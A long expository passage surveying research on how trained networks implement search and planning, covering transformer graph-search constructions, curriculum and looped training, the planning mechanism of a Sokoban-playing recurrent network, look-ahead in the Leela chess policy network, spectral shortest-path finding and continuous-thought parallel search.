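Ye and colleagues found the predicted boundary in trained networks. Two-layer models were reliable for pairs up to nine steps apart, and three-layer models for pairs up to 27 steps apart. Two layers are therefore enough for ten-vertex chains, whose ends are exactly nine steps apart. The failure on these chains came from the training data, which included pairs too far apart for the network to connect by tracing. Training on such pairs rewarded guessing from the number of edges. When the team removed graphs containing them from the training set, standard two-layer transformers solved the chains.

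Ma and Sojoudi compare one-layer and two-layer transformers that write out a depth-first search of a directed graph as a sequence of ordinary tokens. They measure a layer's size by multiplying its number of attention heads, the width of its internal vectors and the bits of precision per number. With one layer, this size must grow at least in proportion to N² on dense graphs with N vertices, because the final token receives only one summary from each head, and together these summaries must carry roughly one bit per edge. With two layers, a size proportional to N log N is enough. For 1,000 vertices, ignoring constant factors, the sizes are about a million and about ten thousand, respectively.

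The first layer of the two-layer construction copies each token's predecessor, which puts both ends of every edge in one place. In the second layer, one head gives a high score to every vertex that the current one leads to and cancels the score of those already visited. Another head gives a lower score to the vertex from which the search first reached the current one. Suppose the search on the example graph has gone from S to A, on to the dead end C, and back to A. The first head now gives D a high score and cancels C's, and the second gives S a lower score, so the search moves to D. C had no unvisited neighbour, so the search followed the lower score back to A.

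This is a textbook algorithm, but the model's written text records the visited vertices, and each forward pass only has to choose one move. Saparov and colleagues had trained three-layer networks on a similar task and found that the networks could learn it on every graph size tested, although larger graphs made it harder.

Adding more layers lets the model look ahead before each move. Ma and Sojoudi construct a k-layer transformer, for any k of at least 3, with a horizon of

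L = 1 + 2^(k−3).

In a model with k layers, the first two collect the edges and neighbours, each of the next k − 3 doubles the reach, and the last chooses the next vertex. The horizon, L, is 2 steps with three layers, 9 with six and 129 with ten. If any unvisited neighbour is within L − 1 steps of the goal, the model moves to the first such neighbour in a fixed order. Otherwise it continues with plain depth-first search.

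On the example graph, a four-layer model has a horizon of 3. At S, it picks B, which is two steps from G, because A is three steps away and fails the test. A five-layer model has a horizon of 5, so both vertices pass, and the model takes the longer route if A comes first in the fixed order. A longer horizon does not produce better paths here, because the test only checks whether the goal is within range. Ma and Sojoudi make the same point in general terms and claim no exponential gain in the overall efficiency of the search.

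Their learning result covers much less than their constructions. They prove that gradient descent with infinitely small steps finds the two-layer depth-first search, and that the trained model works on every directed graph of the same size as the training graphs. The proof assumes that the first layer is fixed and that training changes only the parts of the second that determine where attention goes. All the training examples are relabelled copies of one small graph, in which a short chain leads to a hub with several dead ends. They do not prove that training would find the deeper look-ahead version.

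*Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), by the team that proved the result about backward climbs in trees, uses a broadly similar curriculum. It proves that training on trees of depth one and then depth two can produce a depth-first search that also succeeds on much deeper trees. The proof again applies to a model that takes its search steps one at a time.

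Only the experiments of Saparov and colleagues show set merging in a network that nobody designed to do it, and their network needs fewer layers than the constructions do. Merrill and Sabharwal's transformer would need 30 layers and 68,921 blank tokens as working space for a graph of 41 vertices, while the trained network has six layers and 128 tokens in total. Ma and Sojoudi's construction has a horizon of 9 at six layers, but the trained network handled lookaheads of up to 20. The comparison is not entirely fair, because a construction has to be right on every graph of a given size, and the trained network only on nearly all the graphs in a test. It does show that the layer counts in these constructions are not minimum requirements for a network that learns from examples.

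### Larger models, curricula and loops

In 2024, Saparov and colleagues concluded that making transformers larger would not give them robust search abilities. In their experiments with eight-layer networks, the chance that training succeeded fell towards zero as the graphs grew. When the graphs were fixed at 31 vertices, larger networks improved faster at first but did not need fewer examples to find the full solution. All the networks were small and trained from scratch, with every difficulty mixed together from the beginning. The paper left open the possibility that much larger models, looped transformers or a curriculum, meaning training on gradually harder problems, might change these results.

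Rameshkumar and colleagues tested large language models that write out a chain of thought on problems with lookaheads from 2 to 800. OpenAI's o3-mini had scored 99% and DeepSeek's R1 96% on an older benchmark, but its average lookahead was below about 1.8. On the new problems, accuracy fell abruptly once the lookahead was large enough. Those models are now well over a year old, so the results are weak evidence of where current ones would fail. The tests also measure written reasoning, which can make up for a weak search within each forward pass.

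Saparov's group tested the 2024 claim directly in *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (Huang, Nickell and colleagues, 2026). They trained existing language models to give the next step of a proof without writing anything first, and raised the maximum lookahead by a fixed amount whenever the model got 98% of recent examples right. With increments of eight, Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba, reached 98% accuracy on problems with lookaheads of up to 256. Without the curriculum, its accuracy levelled off at about 45%. With increments of 64, training stalled at a lookahead of 128.

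Size did help under this regime. The team used four models from the Pythia family, which share the same pretraining data, and raised the lookahead by one at a time. They fitted a curve that levels off to the progress of the three largest:

| Model | Parameters | Lookahead reached | Fitted ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 160 million | 9 | none fitted |
| Pythia-410M | 410 million | 46 | 51 |
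| Pythia-1.4B | 1.4 billion | 75 | 82 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2.8 billion | 133 | 235 |

The largest model got furthest, using about half as much computation as the 1.4-billion-parameter one. The ceilings are extrapolations, and the largest model's is far above anything it reached. Size is not the only factor. The much smaller Qwen model has a fitted ceiling of 324, which drops to about 120 if it starts from random weights. Earlier training on ordinary text evidently gives the curriculum something to build on, and the networks from 2024 had no such training.

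These results show what the models can do, but not how they do it. Qwen3-0.6B has far fewer than 256 layers, so it cannot be taking one step per layer. It may be merging sets, but the problems do not require it. The hardest ones consist of two chains that leave a common start, so each vertex on them has a single parent, and a backward version of pointer jumping would be enough. When Huang, Nickell and colleagues allowed up to four branches, the model reached a lookahead of only 64, compared with 128 for two branches on the same budget. Nobody has yet applied the reconstruction method to a model of this kind, and the resources it requires make that difficult.

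Looped transformers, which run the same layers repeatedly, offer another way to extend the reach, since one can add loops after training. Huitao Yang, Jianhao Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, studied a simplified version that decides which vertices of an undirected graph are connected. They prove that after t loops, its internal state is

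Hₜ = E + γ^((3ᵗ−1)/2) · (P^(3ᵗ) − E).

P is a matrix that spreads information one step along the edges, and E is a matrix with the same value for every pair of vertices. Each loop triples the distance information has travelled, from 3 steps to 9 to 27. The network learns the number γ during training. If the training loops were enough to solve every training graph completely, γ would be 1 and the network would compute exact powers of P. If some error remains, γ ends up slightly below 1, which moves the output towards E and reduces the effect of the error.

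This compromise causes errors if the network runs for too many loops, because the uniform part eventually dominates and the network predicts connections that don't exist. With γ at 0.99, for example, the factor in front of the graph's structure is 0.88 after three loops but 0.03 after six. Huitao Yang and colleagues trained a network with three loops on paths of four vertices. With six loops, it recovered the connections in two separate paths of 16 vertices perfectly, but it failed with too few or too many loops. Repeated squaring has no such upper limit, because further rounds change nothing once it has found every connected pair.

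## Building plans from both ends in a Sokoban-playing network

Running the same layers repeatedly can also give a network time to plan. The best-studied example is the Sokoban network. In each level it plays, the player must push four boxes onto four target squares in a walled grid. The player can push only one box at a time and cannot pull, so a box in a corner is stuck there, and a single wrong push can make the level unsolvable. On boards of unlimited size, Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems that can be solved with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the board.

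The network is a Deep Repeating ConvLSTM, or DRC, a design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. An encoder feeds the board into three convolutional recurrent layers, each with 32 channels. Each channel holds one number per square of the board. The three layers run in sequence three times before every move, for a total of nine layers of computation. Each run through the three layers is called a tick.

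The network plays many levels, and training makes choices that lead to higher rewards more likely. This training is model-free, meaning the network is given neither a simulator that predicts what a move will do nor a search algorithm to run on one. The game-playing program MuZero, by contrast, runs Monte Carlo tree search on a learned model of its game.

DRC networks still behave as if they plan. They solve more levels when researchers make the player stay in place for the first few moves, which gives the network extra ticks. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) found that a trained network often gains this time on its own by moving the player in circles before pushing a box. The network's internal plan changes faster during these moves than at other times.

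### Reading a plan from the activations

Extra time could help for reasons other than planning, so Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside a DRC network that solves 97.3% of unseen levels. They guessed that it stores its plan square by square. For each square, one linear probe predicted the direction in which a box would next leave it, and another predicted the direction from which the player would next enter it. Each probe could also predict "never". The team labelled the squares after the network finished each level, because the correct labels depend on its later moves.

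Each probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer held for the square in question. Probes on the second layer predicted each of the four push directions with an F1 score between 0.91 and 0.93. Probes given the same square of the raw board scored 0 for three directions and 0.31 for the fourth, so the network rather than the probe had computed where the boxes would go. When the team also gave the probes the eight neighbouring squares, the second-layer scores rose only to between 0.93 and 0.94, which shows that the network stores each square's part of the plan mostly at that square.

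Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network stores its plan as a list of moves in order. They used much larger probes, which took a whole layer as input, to predict the moves up to ten steps ahead, but these beat their baselines by only a small margin. The network seems to organise its plan by place rather than by time, so a researcher who had probed only for a sequence of moves could easily have concluded that it had no plan.

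Reading the probes after each tick shows how a plan develops. Some routes grow from a box towards a target, others grow from a target back towards a box, and several can grow in the same tick. Plans also change. In one level, the first plan pushes a box up through a corridor, which is impossible because the player can't get underneath it. Later readings show a longer route around the corridor. In another level, the planned routes for two boxes lead to the same target until one switches to a different target. These examples were selected from levels the team designed, so they show that the network can do these things, but not how often it does.

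An experiment on 1,000 levels gives broader support. The team held the player still for five moves, or 15 ticks, and during that time the plan read out by the probes predicted the network's later actions more and more accurately.

The other experiment used levels with a corridor that had a box beside a target at the entrance and another box and target at the far end. Pushing the first box onto the nearer target earns a reward but permanently blocks the corridor. To solve at least half of the levels, the network needed no extra computation when the corridor was two squares long, two extra moves' worth when it was ten, and three when it was fourteen. One would expect this pattern if the plan grows back from the far end a few squares per move.

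### Forcing the longer route

To find out whether the network acts on these plans, Bush and colleagues changed them. Training a probe produces one vector, w, for each possible answer. Adding that vector to the activations g at a square,

g′ = g + w,

should make the network treat the square as if that answer applied to it. The team built 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long path to the boxes, and 200 in which a box could take a short or a long route to a target. Left alone, the network took the shorter option. The team then added the vector for "never" to the squares on the short route and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the network solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated everything with vectors from untrained probes.

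| Layer changed | Player's route: trained | Player's route: random | Box's route: trained | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The trained vectors did better everywhere, but the random ones succeeded surprisingly often. Their results also varied, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points across five sets of vectors. Some of the effect in the earlier layers may therefore come from disturbing the short route in almost any way. The comparison is clearest for box routes in the third layer, where random vectors almost never worked.

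The interventions could also improve the network's play. Without extra time, the network solved none of another 200 corridor levels. When the team added the vector for a player stepping into the corridor, as if the plan had already grown back to the entrance, it solved levels it otherwise failed. These results complete the case that the network plans in the sense Bush and colleagues characterise, which requires forming plans, evaluating them and acting on them.

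Recurrence may not be essential. The team trained a 24-block convolutional network without loops and found what they describe as preliminary evidence of similar planning across its depth. Probes for box pushes improved until about the tenth block, and probes for the player's moves until about the sixteenth. This suggests that the network first determines where the boxes should go and then how the player should move them.

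Reading a plan out of a network has proved easier than explaining how the network builds it, even for AI systems. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a group of AI research agents a trained Sokoban network and Bush and colleagues' question, but no web access. On average, the agents rediscovered 75.8% of Bush and colleagues' findings. They did best on the probing results but failed to find that the network builds plans from both ends.

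### Path channels

Probes can show a plan lengthening from a box, but not which weights make it longer. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues traced much of the procedure to individual weights in *Interpreting learned search* (2025), later published at the ICLR conference as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2026). Their network has the same three layers and three ticks as Bush and colleagues', but it was trained separately, with eight times as much training and a penalty of 0.1 per move instead of 0.01. Their account therefore explains a closely related network rather than the one in the probing experiments.

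The team inspected all 96 channels by hand and sorted them by what their activations mark on the board:

| Group | Channels | What the activations mark |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | squares from which a box will move in one particular direction |
| Player movement | 10 | the same for the player |
| Combined path | 29 | movements in two or more directions |
| Next action | 8 | the player's next move |
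| Entities | 8 | targets, and sometimes boxes or the player |
| Unlabelled | 21 | no clear meaning |

The first three groups make up the 59 path channels. If a box-right channel is active at a square, a box on that square will move right. A route is a chain of active squares, each pointing to the next. A longer route covers more of the board, so the network needs no separate memory slot for each step of a plan.

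The network keeps short-term channels for roughly the next ten moves and long-term channels for moves about ten to fifty steps ahead, because one map is not enough when two boxes cross the same square in different directions. If one box will leave a square to the right and another will later leave it downward, a short-term channel holds "right" and a long-term channel holds "down". After the first push, "down" moves into the short-term channel.

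The update rule shows how this transfer works. At each tick, a channel's new activation at a square is approximately

h = o · tanh(μ + i · j),

where μ is a constant and i, j and o are numbers that the network computes from the surrounding activations. The value of j lies between 0 and 1 and works like a valve. As long as "right" is active in the short-term channel, it pushes j for "down" towards 0, which keeps the short-term "down" channel inactive. Once the box has moved right, the activation for that step disappears, the valve opens, and the long-term channel can pass "down" on. The formula is a simplification, because it replaces a further store of information with its average. Making that replacement in the real network lowered its performance by about 21%.

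To test whether the plan persists in the path channels, Taufeeque and colleagues erased the channels' memory at each move, replacing their contents with what the network would compute from the previous board alone, starting from a blank state. On medium-difficulty levels, erasing all 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. The number of channels alone doesn't explain the difference, because erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered the rate by 41.3%.

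They also edited the channels on 10,000 moves to make the player take a different next move. Edits to the box-movement channels succeeded 86.3% of the time, slightly more often than edits based on probes (82.5%). Edits to the player-movement channels succeeded 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for probe-based edits. These rates are lower partly because the player-movement channels matter only when the player isn't pushing a box, and the test included moves when it was. Edits to the next-action channels worked about 99% of the time, which is expected because those channels are so close to the output.

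### How routes grow and disappear

The encoder starts the process with weights that respond to boxes, targets and the player by activating short segments in the path channels. Segments at a box run forward in the direction of a possible push, while those at a target cover the squares from which a box could arrive.

The recurrent layers then extend the segments with kernels, small grids of weights that determine how each square affects its neighbours. The box-right channel has a forward kernel, which activates the square to the right of an active one, and a backward kernel, which activates the square to the left. Applying the forward kernel repeatedly extends a route onward from a box, and applying the backward kernel repeatedly extends a route back from a target. Other kernels make turns by passing activation from one direction's channel to another's. These have smaller weights, so a route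 usually goes straight until something stops it.

Walls, boxes and targets stop a route by making negative contributions to the path channels. Without these contributions, the kernels would extend the route past the target or into a wall.

The same kernels also remove routes that lead nowhere. Taufeeque and colleagues traced an example on a 20-by-20 board. A route growing backward from the target reaches a junction where it could go straight or turn, and it goes straight because the weights for that direction are larger. It hits a wall, turns, and hits a second wall, which produces a strong negative activation. The kernels spread this activation back along the route, just as they spread positive activation earlier, until the route is weak enough at the junction for the alternative to take over. The new branch then joins the route coming from the box.

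The team tested this by making the negative activations at the second wall positive. The network then kept the dead end and planned a route through the wall. They repeated the test on 512 levels, in cases where part of a plan had suddenly lost more than half its activation next to a square with negative activation. Making the activation at that square positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels, but only 48.9% for short-term ones. Negative activations in short-term channels also have other functions, such as choosing between directions, which may explain some of the difference.

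The network then uses the box routes to plan the player's path. The player-movement channels copy each planned push, shifted by one square because the player must stand behind the box. Other kernels extend a path from the player to that position. The next-action channels select the part of this path at the player's current square, which the output layers convert into a move.

### One box and two equally good routes

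Suppose that a box stands in the top left corner of an open area and its target is three squares down and three to the right. The box can go down and then right, or right and then down, and both routes take six pushes. Once the segments have grown, the path channels contain both:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | box: ↓ and → | → | → | ↓ |
| Row 2 | ↓ | | | ↓ |
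| Row 3 | ↓ | | | ↓ |
| Row 4 | → | → | → | target |

The segments from the box supply the first part of each route, and the segments from the target supply the last part. The routes conflict only at the square under the box, where both "down" and "right" are active. The network has to select one before it can push.

It does so through what the team calls a winner-takes-all mechanism. In the short-term channels, each direction strengthens itself and weakens the others at the same square. A stripped-down version with weights of roughly the size that the team measured is

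d′ = 0.5d − 0.2r and r′ = 0.5r − 0.2d,

where d and r are the activations for "down" and "right". If they start at 1.00 and 0.90, they go to 0.32 and 0.25, then to about 0.11 and 0.06, and then to 0.04 and 0.01. In the fourth round, "right" turns negative. Both numbers shrink here because the example leaves out the other inputs that keep the winner active in the real network, but the gap between them grows relative to their size.

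In the level that Taufeeque and colleagues studied, both routes were visible by the second tick, and the network had chosen "down" by the sixth, within the computation for its first two moves. "Down" won because its self-strengthening weights are slightly larger. When the team set the weights between the two directions to zero, both routes stayed active. The long-term channels do not compete in this way, so they can store plans for later without interference.

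### Departures from textbook bidirectional search

Bush and colleagues compare the procedure to bidirectional search that extends many routes in parallel, and the network's weights support much of the comparison. The network builds plans from both ends and abandons routes that fail, but it lacks several parts that the textbook algorithm needs.

Textbook search treats each arrangement of the whole board as one vertex, and each push leads from one arrangement to another. One player and four identical boxes can be arranged in about 38 million ways on an empty eight-by-eight board. The learned procedure plans for each box largely separately, on a map with one place per square, and never represents whole-board arrangements as vertices. This saves a great deal of computation. However, pushing one box may block another, and extending routes separately does not reveal this. The probing experiments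 suggest that the network resolves some of these conflicts, but the team that analysed the weights has not fully explained how.

The network also keeps no list of explored states. The path channels show the currently active routes, and nothing in the reconstructed mechanism records a route after it has faded. Textbook bidirectional search keeps a record of explored states for each of its two trees, and it needs these records to detect when the trees meet. The Sokoban network has no known test for meeting. Segments from a box and from a target use the same channels and arrows, so they form a continuous route as soon as they touch.

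The network extends all the partial routes for all the boxes at once, rather than one vertex at a time. Each route grows slowly, because a 3-by-3 kernel adds only one square per layer, whereas reachable-set merging can double its reach with every layer. The network partly makes up for this by keeping copies of the plan in all three layers, so a route can gain several squares per move. Because the network is recurrent, it can keep extending routes for as many moves as it needs.

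### Why shorter routes usually win

In reinforcement learning, a value function estimates how much reward will follow from a given situation. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the path activations do a similar job, because their size determines which routes the network keeps. A dead end lowers the activation all along the route to it, so information about a distant wall reaches the square where the network has to choose a route. In their slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, they more cautiously call this "sort of a value function".

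The path activations differ from a value function in how they treat route length. Training subtracted 0.1 from the reward for every move, so an accurate value function would rate a longer route lower. To test whether the path activations do this, the team built a level with routes of 13 and 7 squares from a box to a target. The longer route loses 0.6 more reward even if we count only the pushes. The team wrote most of both routes into the network's activations, leaving each two squares short of the target. The network completed both and chose the longer one, which had reached the target with higher activation because its final stretch was straight. When the team left the longer route three squares short and the shorter one two, the network chose the shorter one.

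The network therefore seems to select the route that connects first or, if several connect at once, the one with the strongest activation. In normal play this is usually the shorter route. If both ends of a route grow by one square per round, a route of 7 squares joins up after about four rounds and one of 13 squares after about seven. By then, the winner-takes-all mechanism may already have removed the longer route. Breadth-first search also favours short routes without comparing their lengths, but unlike the network, it guarantees a shortest one.

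The experiment used a single level, and the team supplied most of both routes. Activation fades along very long routes that the network builds itself, so length might still count against a route in a way this experiment could not show. The network also has a separate output trained to predict future reward, so that output has to take length into account. Taufeeque and colleagues think it probably counts the active squares in the path channels. If so, the network computes something that depends on length but doesn't use it to choose between routes. The team bases its claim that the network is a mesa-optimizer on the value-like activations, and regards the missing length penalty as a harmless difference between what the network learned to value and what training rewarded.

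### Larger boards and other training runs

If the account is right, it should help explain when the network fails. The network trained on 10-by-10 boards, and it can solve some larger ones if a small probe replaces its final layers, which accept only the original size. But it fails on zigzag levels larger than 15 by 15, and on the level with the two dead ends at 30 by 30 and 40 by 40. It fails because activation in the path channels fades as a route gets longer, so the two ends never meet.

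Taufeeque and colleagues therefore multiplied the kernels that update the hidden state by 1.2. The network then solved the 40-by-40 level and zigzags of up to 25 by 25. With a factor of 1.4, the plan for the 40-by-40 level got stuck in a loop, and activations elsewhere on the board became chaotic. The improvement at 1.2 is good evidence that fading was the problem. But strengthening only the kernels of the path channels worked less well, which suggests that other channels also help to sustain a plan.

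The team trained four more networks from different random starting points and found similar structures in them. An automatic method identified an average of about 27 box-movement channels and 7 player-movement channels in each of the five networks. All five had kernels that extend routes forward and backward, and most had a clear winner-takes-all pattern. The automatic labels agreed only moderately with the team's own labels on the original network (an F1 score of 0.74), so the exact counts are less reliable than the overall pattern. In the original network, the winner-takes-all weights appeared after about 19 million of 2 billion training steps, then grew stronger but kept the same pattern.

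Parts of the network's behaviour remain unexplained. The 21 unlabelled channels seem to matter more on difficult levels, where they may influence which routes the network favours. The network sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another, and then returns to the first to save steps, and the reconstructed mechanism doesn't explain when the network switches boxes. Moving the player by one square or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle can also change which route the network chooses, sometimes for the worse.

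## Look-ahead in chess networks, spectral path-finding and planned rhymes

The Sokoban network can gain planning time by stalling, because it runs its layers again before every move. A network without loops has to fit any planning into one forward pass. An example is the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, the strongest chess engine built around a neural network. It takes a board position and gives every legal move a probability. The full engine uses these probabilities to guide a Monte Carlo tree search, but the policy network alone reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

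### One line of play in a chess network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, asked whether the policy network looks ahead internally. The network is a 15-layer transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token. It was trained to match the moves favoured by tree searches that an earlier network had guided, not to reproduce the steps of those searches.

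The team counts each side's turn as one move, so the player makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second. They used about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves but a smaller version of it does not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, it should hold information about h4 while it is still choosing the knight move.

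Activation patching supports this. For each puzzle, the team made a small change to the position, such as removing a piece, that strongly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then copied activations from the changed position into the original run, one square and one layer at a time. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the correct first move, log(p/(1 − p)) for a move with probability p, by 1.88 on average. That would take a probability from 50% to 13%. Of the remaining squares, excluding the changed square and the first move's destination, the most influential one in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would take 50% to 37%.

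One attention head in layer 12 often copies information from the third move's destination to the first move's. Setting the one attention weight that does this to zero, out of about 1.5 million in the network, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 weights together had much less effect. Other heads follow the moves of particular pieces, such as knights or rooks. Stopping the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information out of the third move's destination lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the longer puzzles. The network seems to use these heads partly to work out what a piece could do from its future square.

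Finally, a probe predicted the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network. The choice of puzzles made a high score more likely, because each has a single best line that Leela gets right, so the result doesn't show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary positions.

These experiments follow one expected line of play. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares several lines, which is what they would call search. Patching the square of the second move, the opponent's reply, had little effect, although a search would have to consider that reply to know whether a line works. They suggest that the replies in these puzzles may be obvious.

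### Evidence for a second line

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, looked for signs that Leela compares moves. The study used 609 puzzles with two roughly equal lines of play, A and B, where Leela gives each first move a probability of about one half. Patching the square of B's third move often made A's first move more likely, and vice versa. In the type of puzzle that the layer-12 head responds to, the head carried information back along each line separately. The network therefore represents continuations of both first moves, and these representations affect its choice.

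This is weaker than evidence of a step that compares whole lines. The output layer converts scores into probabilities that add up to 1, so anything that lowers B's score makes A more likely. If both start at 50% and B's score falls by 1, A rises to 73%, even if nothing earlier in the network relates the two. But a textbook search can also score its options separately and compare only the final scores. It is still unproven that the network generates a range of lines and evaluates where each one leads. The puzzles contain only two options, and Cruz selected puzzles where the network was already divided between the two.

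Cruz found that the look-ahead also extends beyond three moves, with effects for the fifth move and weak ones for the seventh, which seems to be near the limit. The same head contributes at these distances, and its role depends on how the destination squares relate to each other. It responds most when the opponent captures on the square the player has just moved to and the player's next move is to a different square. This holds whether the pattern occurs in moves one to three or three to five, which suggests a reusable operation. But other heads specialise, and the layer-12 head matters more when checkmate is near. Cruz concludes that the experiments cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

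### Solutions that the last layers discard

Even when look-ahead finds the right move, the network may not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) used a version of the logit lens, which applies a network's output stage to its intermediate layers, and found puzzles in which an intermediate layer ranks the correct move first but the final output does not. Using nearly the same selection rules as Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 solved ones.

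Look-ahead still works in the forgotten puzzles. Patching and removing attention weights produced the same patterns as before, with somewhat smaller effects, and the probe for the third move reached 79% accuracy, versus 90% on solved puzzles. The correct line involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% the network plays a quiet move instead. In 63.4%, the correct move still ranks first after the last attention component, so the final feedforward component must displace it.

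Sandmann and colleagues attribute this to a learned preference for safe play. To test this explanation, they shifted the activations in layer 13 so that the network put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the change raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, although the network now failed 129 it had solved before. The last layer is useful in most positions. In a tournament between the layers' readouts, the next-to-last layer was rated 1,670 and the full network 2,268.

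The training objective does not explain the mistakes either. When the team ran the original training search on the forgotten puzzles, the search spent an average of 93.1% of its visits on the correct move. Leela also has a value output, which estimates the chance of winning from a position. In 97.0% of cases, it rates the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move Leela plays. A one-step search with these estimates would therefore usually prefer the correct move to the one the network chose. A textbook search returns the option its evaluation ranks highest, but in the policy network the result of look-ahead is only one influence on the output, and a general preference can outweigh it.

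### Coordinates in place of exploration

A network can also find a path with no sign of looking ahead along it. In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers to write out shortest paths between two vertices in graphs with 3 to 10 vertices and two-way edges. On test graphs that were not in the training set, the network's accuracy was 99.42%. The team found no evidence that the network works outward step by step. Instead, the first layer seems to give every edge a position in an abstract space, where edges that are close in the graph tend to be close together.

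The team compared these positions with a standard construction from spectral graph theory, which studies graphs through matrices. The matrix has one row and one column per edge. Its entry for edges i and j is

1 if i = j, −1/√(dᵢdⱼ) if i and j share a vertex, and 0 otherwise,

where dᵢ is the number of other edges that touch edge i. An eigenvector of this matrix is a list of numbers, one per edge, that the matrix only rescales. The scaling factor is its eigenvalue. Eigenvectors with small nonzero eigenvalues change gradually across the graph, so neighbouring edges tend to get similar numbers, which can serve as coordinates. If we make every edge of the example graph two-way, the first two coordinates are:

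| Edge | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| S–A | −0.38 | 0.23 |
| S–B | 0.04 | 0.51 |
| A–C | −0.42 | 0.00 |
| A–D | −0.38 | −0.23 |
| B–E | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| D–F | 0.04 | −0.51 |
| E–G | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| F–G | 0.37 | −0.43 |

To find a route from S to G, the method compares the edges at S with the edges at G. S–B is 0.69 from E–G, while S–A is at least 0.91 from either edge at G, so the first step goes to B. From B, the nearest option is B–E, which is 0.45 from E–G. From E, the edge E–G leads to the goal. This gives the shorter route, S–B–E–G, without listing any routes.

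In the trained network, some second-layer attention heads attend to the edges at the current vertex and others to the edges at the goal, as this procedure requires. Distances between the network's edge vectors correlated strongly with distances between the spectral coordinates (0.92 in the four-head network). When Cohen and colleagues programmed the procedure directly, it found shortest paths in 99.32% of test cases. A single coordinate was enough for about 80% of graphs. Others needed more, and the team reports how many each graph needed, so a version that fixed the number in advance might do worse.

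This evidence is mostly correlational, and two procedures with similar accuracy can still work differently. The team did not move an edge's vector to see whether the network's route changed, and they don't explain how a single layer computes the coordinates. They did correctly predict how large the network's internal vectors must be. A graph with ten vertices can have 45 edges, so the vectors should need at least 45 numbers. Networks with 64 learned the task, while those with 32 failed but could learn it when graphs had no more than 25 edges. This result doesn't show which procedure the networks use, because other ways of giving each edge its own code would also need that much space.

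The procedure keeps no frontier and constructs no alternative routes. It only ranks the edges at the current vertex by estimated distance to the goal. Value iteration also ends by moving to the best-ranked neighbour, but it ranks neighbours by their exact distances to one goal. The spectral coordinates are the same for every goal and only approximate the distances. The network erred more often when several routes were almost as short as the best one, which is consistent with its use of approximate distances.

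### A search frontier in one vector

Other networks clearly explore but combine all the possibilities in one place. In a written chain of thought, a language model has to choose one token at each step. Chain of continuous thought (Coconut), which Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, skips that choice by feeding the vector from the model's last layer back in as the next input. Each such vector is called a continuous thought.

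Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, prove that continuous thoughts let a two-layer transformer search a directed graph in parallel. The question names a start and two candidate destinations, only one of which the start can reach. After c steps, the thought is

t_c = (1/√|V_c|) · Σ u_v,

where V_c is the set of vertices within c steps of the start, u_v is the vector for vertex v, and the sum runs over all vertices in V_c. On the directed example graph, t₁ is (S + A + B)/√3 and t₂ is (S + A + B + C + D + E)/√6. The third thought also includes F and G. If the candidates are G and an isolated vertex H, the network checks which is more strongly present in t₃ and answers G.

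The first layer copies both ends of every edge into a marker token that follows the edge. At each step, the current thought attends in the second layer to every edge whose starting vertex it contains and adds the vertex at the other end. The feedforward component then removes weak, accidental contributions and evens out the weights. Each thought extends the set's reach by one edge, while reachable-set merging can double the reach with each layer. The number of thoughts needed is at most the graph's diameter, the greatest distance between any two connected vertices. With written steps, the best known result for a transformer of fixed depth needs a number of steps that grows with the square of the number of vertices.

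The team then trained a two-layer network from scratch on questions that take three or four steps. It answered almost all of them correctly, while networks of the same size that wrote out their steps, or used no steps at all, got about 75% right, compared with 50% for guessing. A 12-layer network with written steps reached 83%. The learned attention resembled the construction but was less even. At the second step, the average score was 0.03 for edges from unreachable vertices, 0.71 for edges from reachable vertices, 1.00 for edges leaving the current frontier and 1.72 for frontier edges on the correct path. The network thus explores broadly but already gives more weight to promising options.

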